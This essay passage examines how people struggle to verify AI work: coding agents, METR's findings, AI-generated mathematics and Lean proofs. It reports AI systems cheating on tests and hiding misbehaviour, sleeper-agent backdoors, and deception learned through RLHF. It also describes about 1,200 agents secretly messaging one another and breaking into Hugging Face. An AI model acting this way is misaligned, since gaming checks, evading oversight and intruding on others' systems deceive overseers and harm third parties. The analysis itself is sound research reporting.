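Developers can no longer assume that a model will cooperate with the people checking it. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time. Counting them as successes raised that length to over 270 hours.

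Cheating on a test doesn't show that a model has hidden aims, because training that rewards high scores could also produce cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Kenton and colleagues came a little closer to testing hidden aims by telling the solver to give wrong answers and then training it as usual. The solver soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test and leave to future work the study of misbehaviour learned in training. Training can easily override a prompt because solving the problem earns more reward than following the instruction. An aim learned in training may be harder to remove, especially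 if the model can pursue it without losing reward.

Some researchers hope to detect deception by looking inside the model instead of judging its answers. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier work had used one to recognise flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write them whenever a certain trigger appeared. That probe scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wen and colleagues' version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs through ordinary RLHF.

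## Software and mathematics that people already struggle to check

In 2026, people who reviewed AI-written work experienced both gaps outside the laboratory. Programmers mostly lacked time to check the work. Mathematicians also lacked time, and some said they could not follow what they were reading.

### Code reviewers with twice the load

In many software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer submitted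 44 a month, up from 21.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

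For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each reviewer commented on about as many as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 of the first 100 to 99 of the later 310.

This looks like an effort gap. The reviewers were engineers at the same company, and they could do only a roughly fixed amount of careful reading. However, He and colleagues did not test whether reviewers with more time would have found more errors. Some approvals without comments may also have been reasonable, because an automated reviewer had already commented.

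The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers can only revert a mistake after someone notices it. People notice a crash within hours, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years, and careful readers are most useful for catching the second kind of mistake. The researchers also say that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller changes.

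Automated reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem elsewhere. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also describes StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research finding that many pull requests written by AI agents in public code repositories get no human review, and that the people involved often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code.

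An effort gap like this one could become a competence gap. Engineers who stop reading their company's code will gradually stop understanding it, and after a few years a free afternoon may no longer be enough for them to judge a change. In the earlier notation, A(∞) itself would fall. He and colleagues cite other research suggesting that AI tools weaken developers' understanding of their code and that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check it.

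### Seventy thousand messages in six days

Investigators of an AI incident faced a more extreme version of the same shortage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened.

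METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to go through, along with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds per message and no time for the transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 of free API credits and write that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

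The report acknowledges that this affected the results. The investigators merged two categories of message because their AI classifier was especially bad at telling them apart. They also thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They corrected that mistake by spending more time, as one would expect in an effort gap.

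People can answer some questions by reading only a sample. When the investigators looked at 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to one leading agent, which is enough to show that such assignments were common. But if only one of the 1,200 agents had done something, a random sample of 30 would have a one in forty chance of including that agent.

One investigator, in a thread reposted by The Code, thought the team had reached "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, but expected this sort of work to get harder. The investigator added that the team had no strong reason to think the AIs helping them would sabotage the investigation. Otherwise, delegating the reading would have been much riskier, since nobody had time to check most of what the AIs reported.

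### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to well-known open problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof that a computer can check.

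Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without formal proofs could be wrong. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no formal proof. If a specialist needed a month to check each one, the checking would take 18 years of specialists' time, while the model would have needed about 650 hours to produce the results.

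The first errors in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came to light within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae says experts detected the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

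Mathematicians have neither confirmed nor refuted most of the other results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that lack a formal proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help reviewers, because a model that usually reports its failures deserves more trust than one that produces a confident proof every time.

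Part of the difficulty was understanding the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Another result was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which experts had still not verified in late November, according to a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist quoted in the summary, whose own work the result had simplified, did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

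I don't think the evidence yet shows that this is the first competence gap relative to everyone. The manuscripts had been public for less than two months, so mathematicians have seen only the start of A(t), which may be low now and still rise for years. Human proofs can also take years to check. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, and after several years his referees said they were only 99% certain of it. Bad writing also makes a proof harder to follow, so a better-written version might remove much of the difficulty. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the papers he looked at did at least cite other mathematicians better.

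On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but mathematicians could not read the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else was in the position of the judge in a hidden-text experiment, but without verified quotations.

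### What a proof assistant checks

Hales settled the doubts about his proof by leading a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite it in a form that computers could check. Computers can also check OpenAI's formal proofs, which are written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person first writes it as a precise formal statement, then writes a proof in which every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Lean lets people leave a gap by writing "sorry", so a reader also has to confirm that the proof has no gaps and assumes no extra axioms.

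This helps the layman with the thirty-page proof more than any method described so far. In a formal version of the proof, Lean would reject the faulty step on page nineteen until someone proved the missing condition. The layman could run the check on a laptop and learn that the theorem is true without knowing what a limit is. The check would work even if the proof's author were trying to mislead him, because Lean rejects a step that breaks the rules however well someone argues for it.

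Formal proofs also save specialists time. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten other results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. To confirm that these proofs establish the right theorems, a person needs to read only the formal statements and the definitions they use.

Someone still has to read those statements and confirm that they say what the mathematicians meant. Suppose a model claims to have proved something important about a certain kind of number, but defines the kind so that no such numbers exist. Lean will accept the proof, just as it would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. That statement is true but worthless, because there are no even primes greater than 2.

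A mathematician would spot that easily, but a layman might not, and the definitions in real research can be much harder to read. So the competence gap in judging a proof has two parts: following the argument and understanding the statement it is meant to prove. Lean removes nearly all of the first part and leaves the second. For most theorems the second part is far smaller, because many more mathematicians can understand the statement than can follow the proof. But a model would also have the most to gain by cheating on the statement. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its work, and also let it write the formal statement, it can get the same reward for proving an easier statement as for proving the right one.

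### A correct theorem with a different proof

A Lean proof can also be correct when the paper beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a bad proof, which claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are never negative in this range. At x = 0 that formula gives −1, but p(0) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was fine.

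They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a slightly different method. Another estimate differs in both content and proof.

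Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the code does not show that the paper is correct, so the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument or use one of its lemmas, because Lean may never have checked that lemma in the form the paper gives.

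They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But a person can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did themselves. *Unit* (2026) suggests making that comparison easier by giving each idea in the written proof its own definition in the formal one, and each lemma its own formal counterpart. The written proof then has to be longer than usual, so mathematicians would have to spend more time to get the extra assurance.

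Lean also does not check whether a result is new. When experts read the ten August results closely, they found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American.

### Work with no formal statement

Mathematicians have the advantage of precise statements to prove, and programmers can sometimes write them too. A formal specification for a program that sorts a list could require each item in the output to be at least as large as the one before. But a program that always returned an empty list would meet that specification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and such a requirement is easy to forget even for a task this simple.

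Most work has no such specification, and for much of it nobody knows how to write one. The engineers in the study by He and colleagues would need one for every change, covering things like whether a new page is pleasant to use. A summary of a novel would need a formal account of the plot, which someone could write only after reading the book. A safety assessment may depend on a judgement about which experts disagree (see the earlier discussion of splitting up hard questions). Checking work like this still requires someone who can tell good from bad.

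Sometimes they can. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of API credits for each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission:

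| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The original authors had worked on the same questions for months and easily recognised these flaws. So these experts had no competence gap, at least with these two pieces of mid-2026 AI research.

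The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, through dozens of rounds of revision, and raised many of the same objections, which suggests the flaws were fairly easy to see. Rejecting a bad paper is little evidence that the same expert would catch one subtle mistake in a better paper, which would be a harder test. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the outcome.

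Judging was the main obstacle. Each review needed someone who knew the exact question and could spend days on the answer, so the researchers managed only two papers. Ordinary conference reviewers may have a few hours and much less expertise. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An agent can produce a paper in six days, but very few of those papers will be read by someone who has already spent months on the same question.
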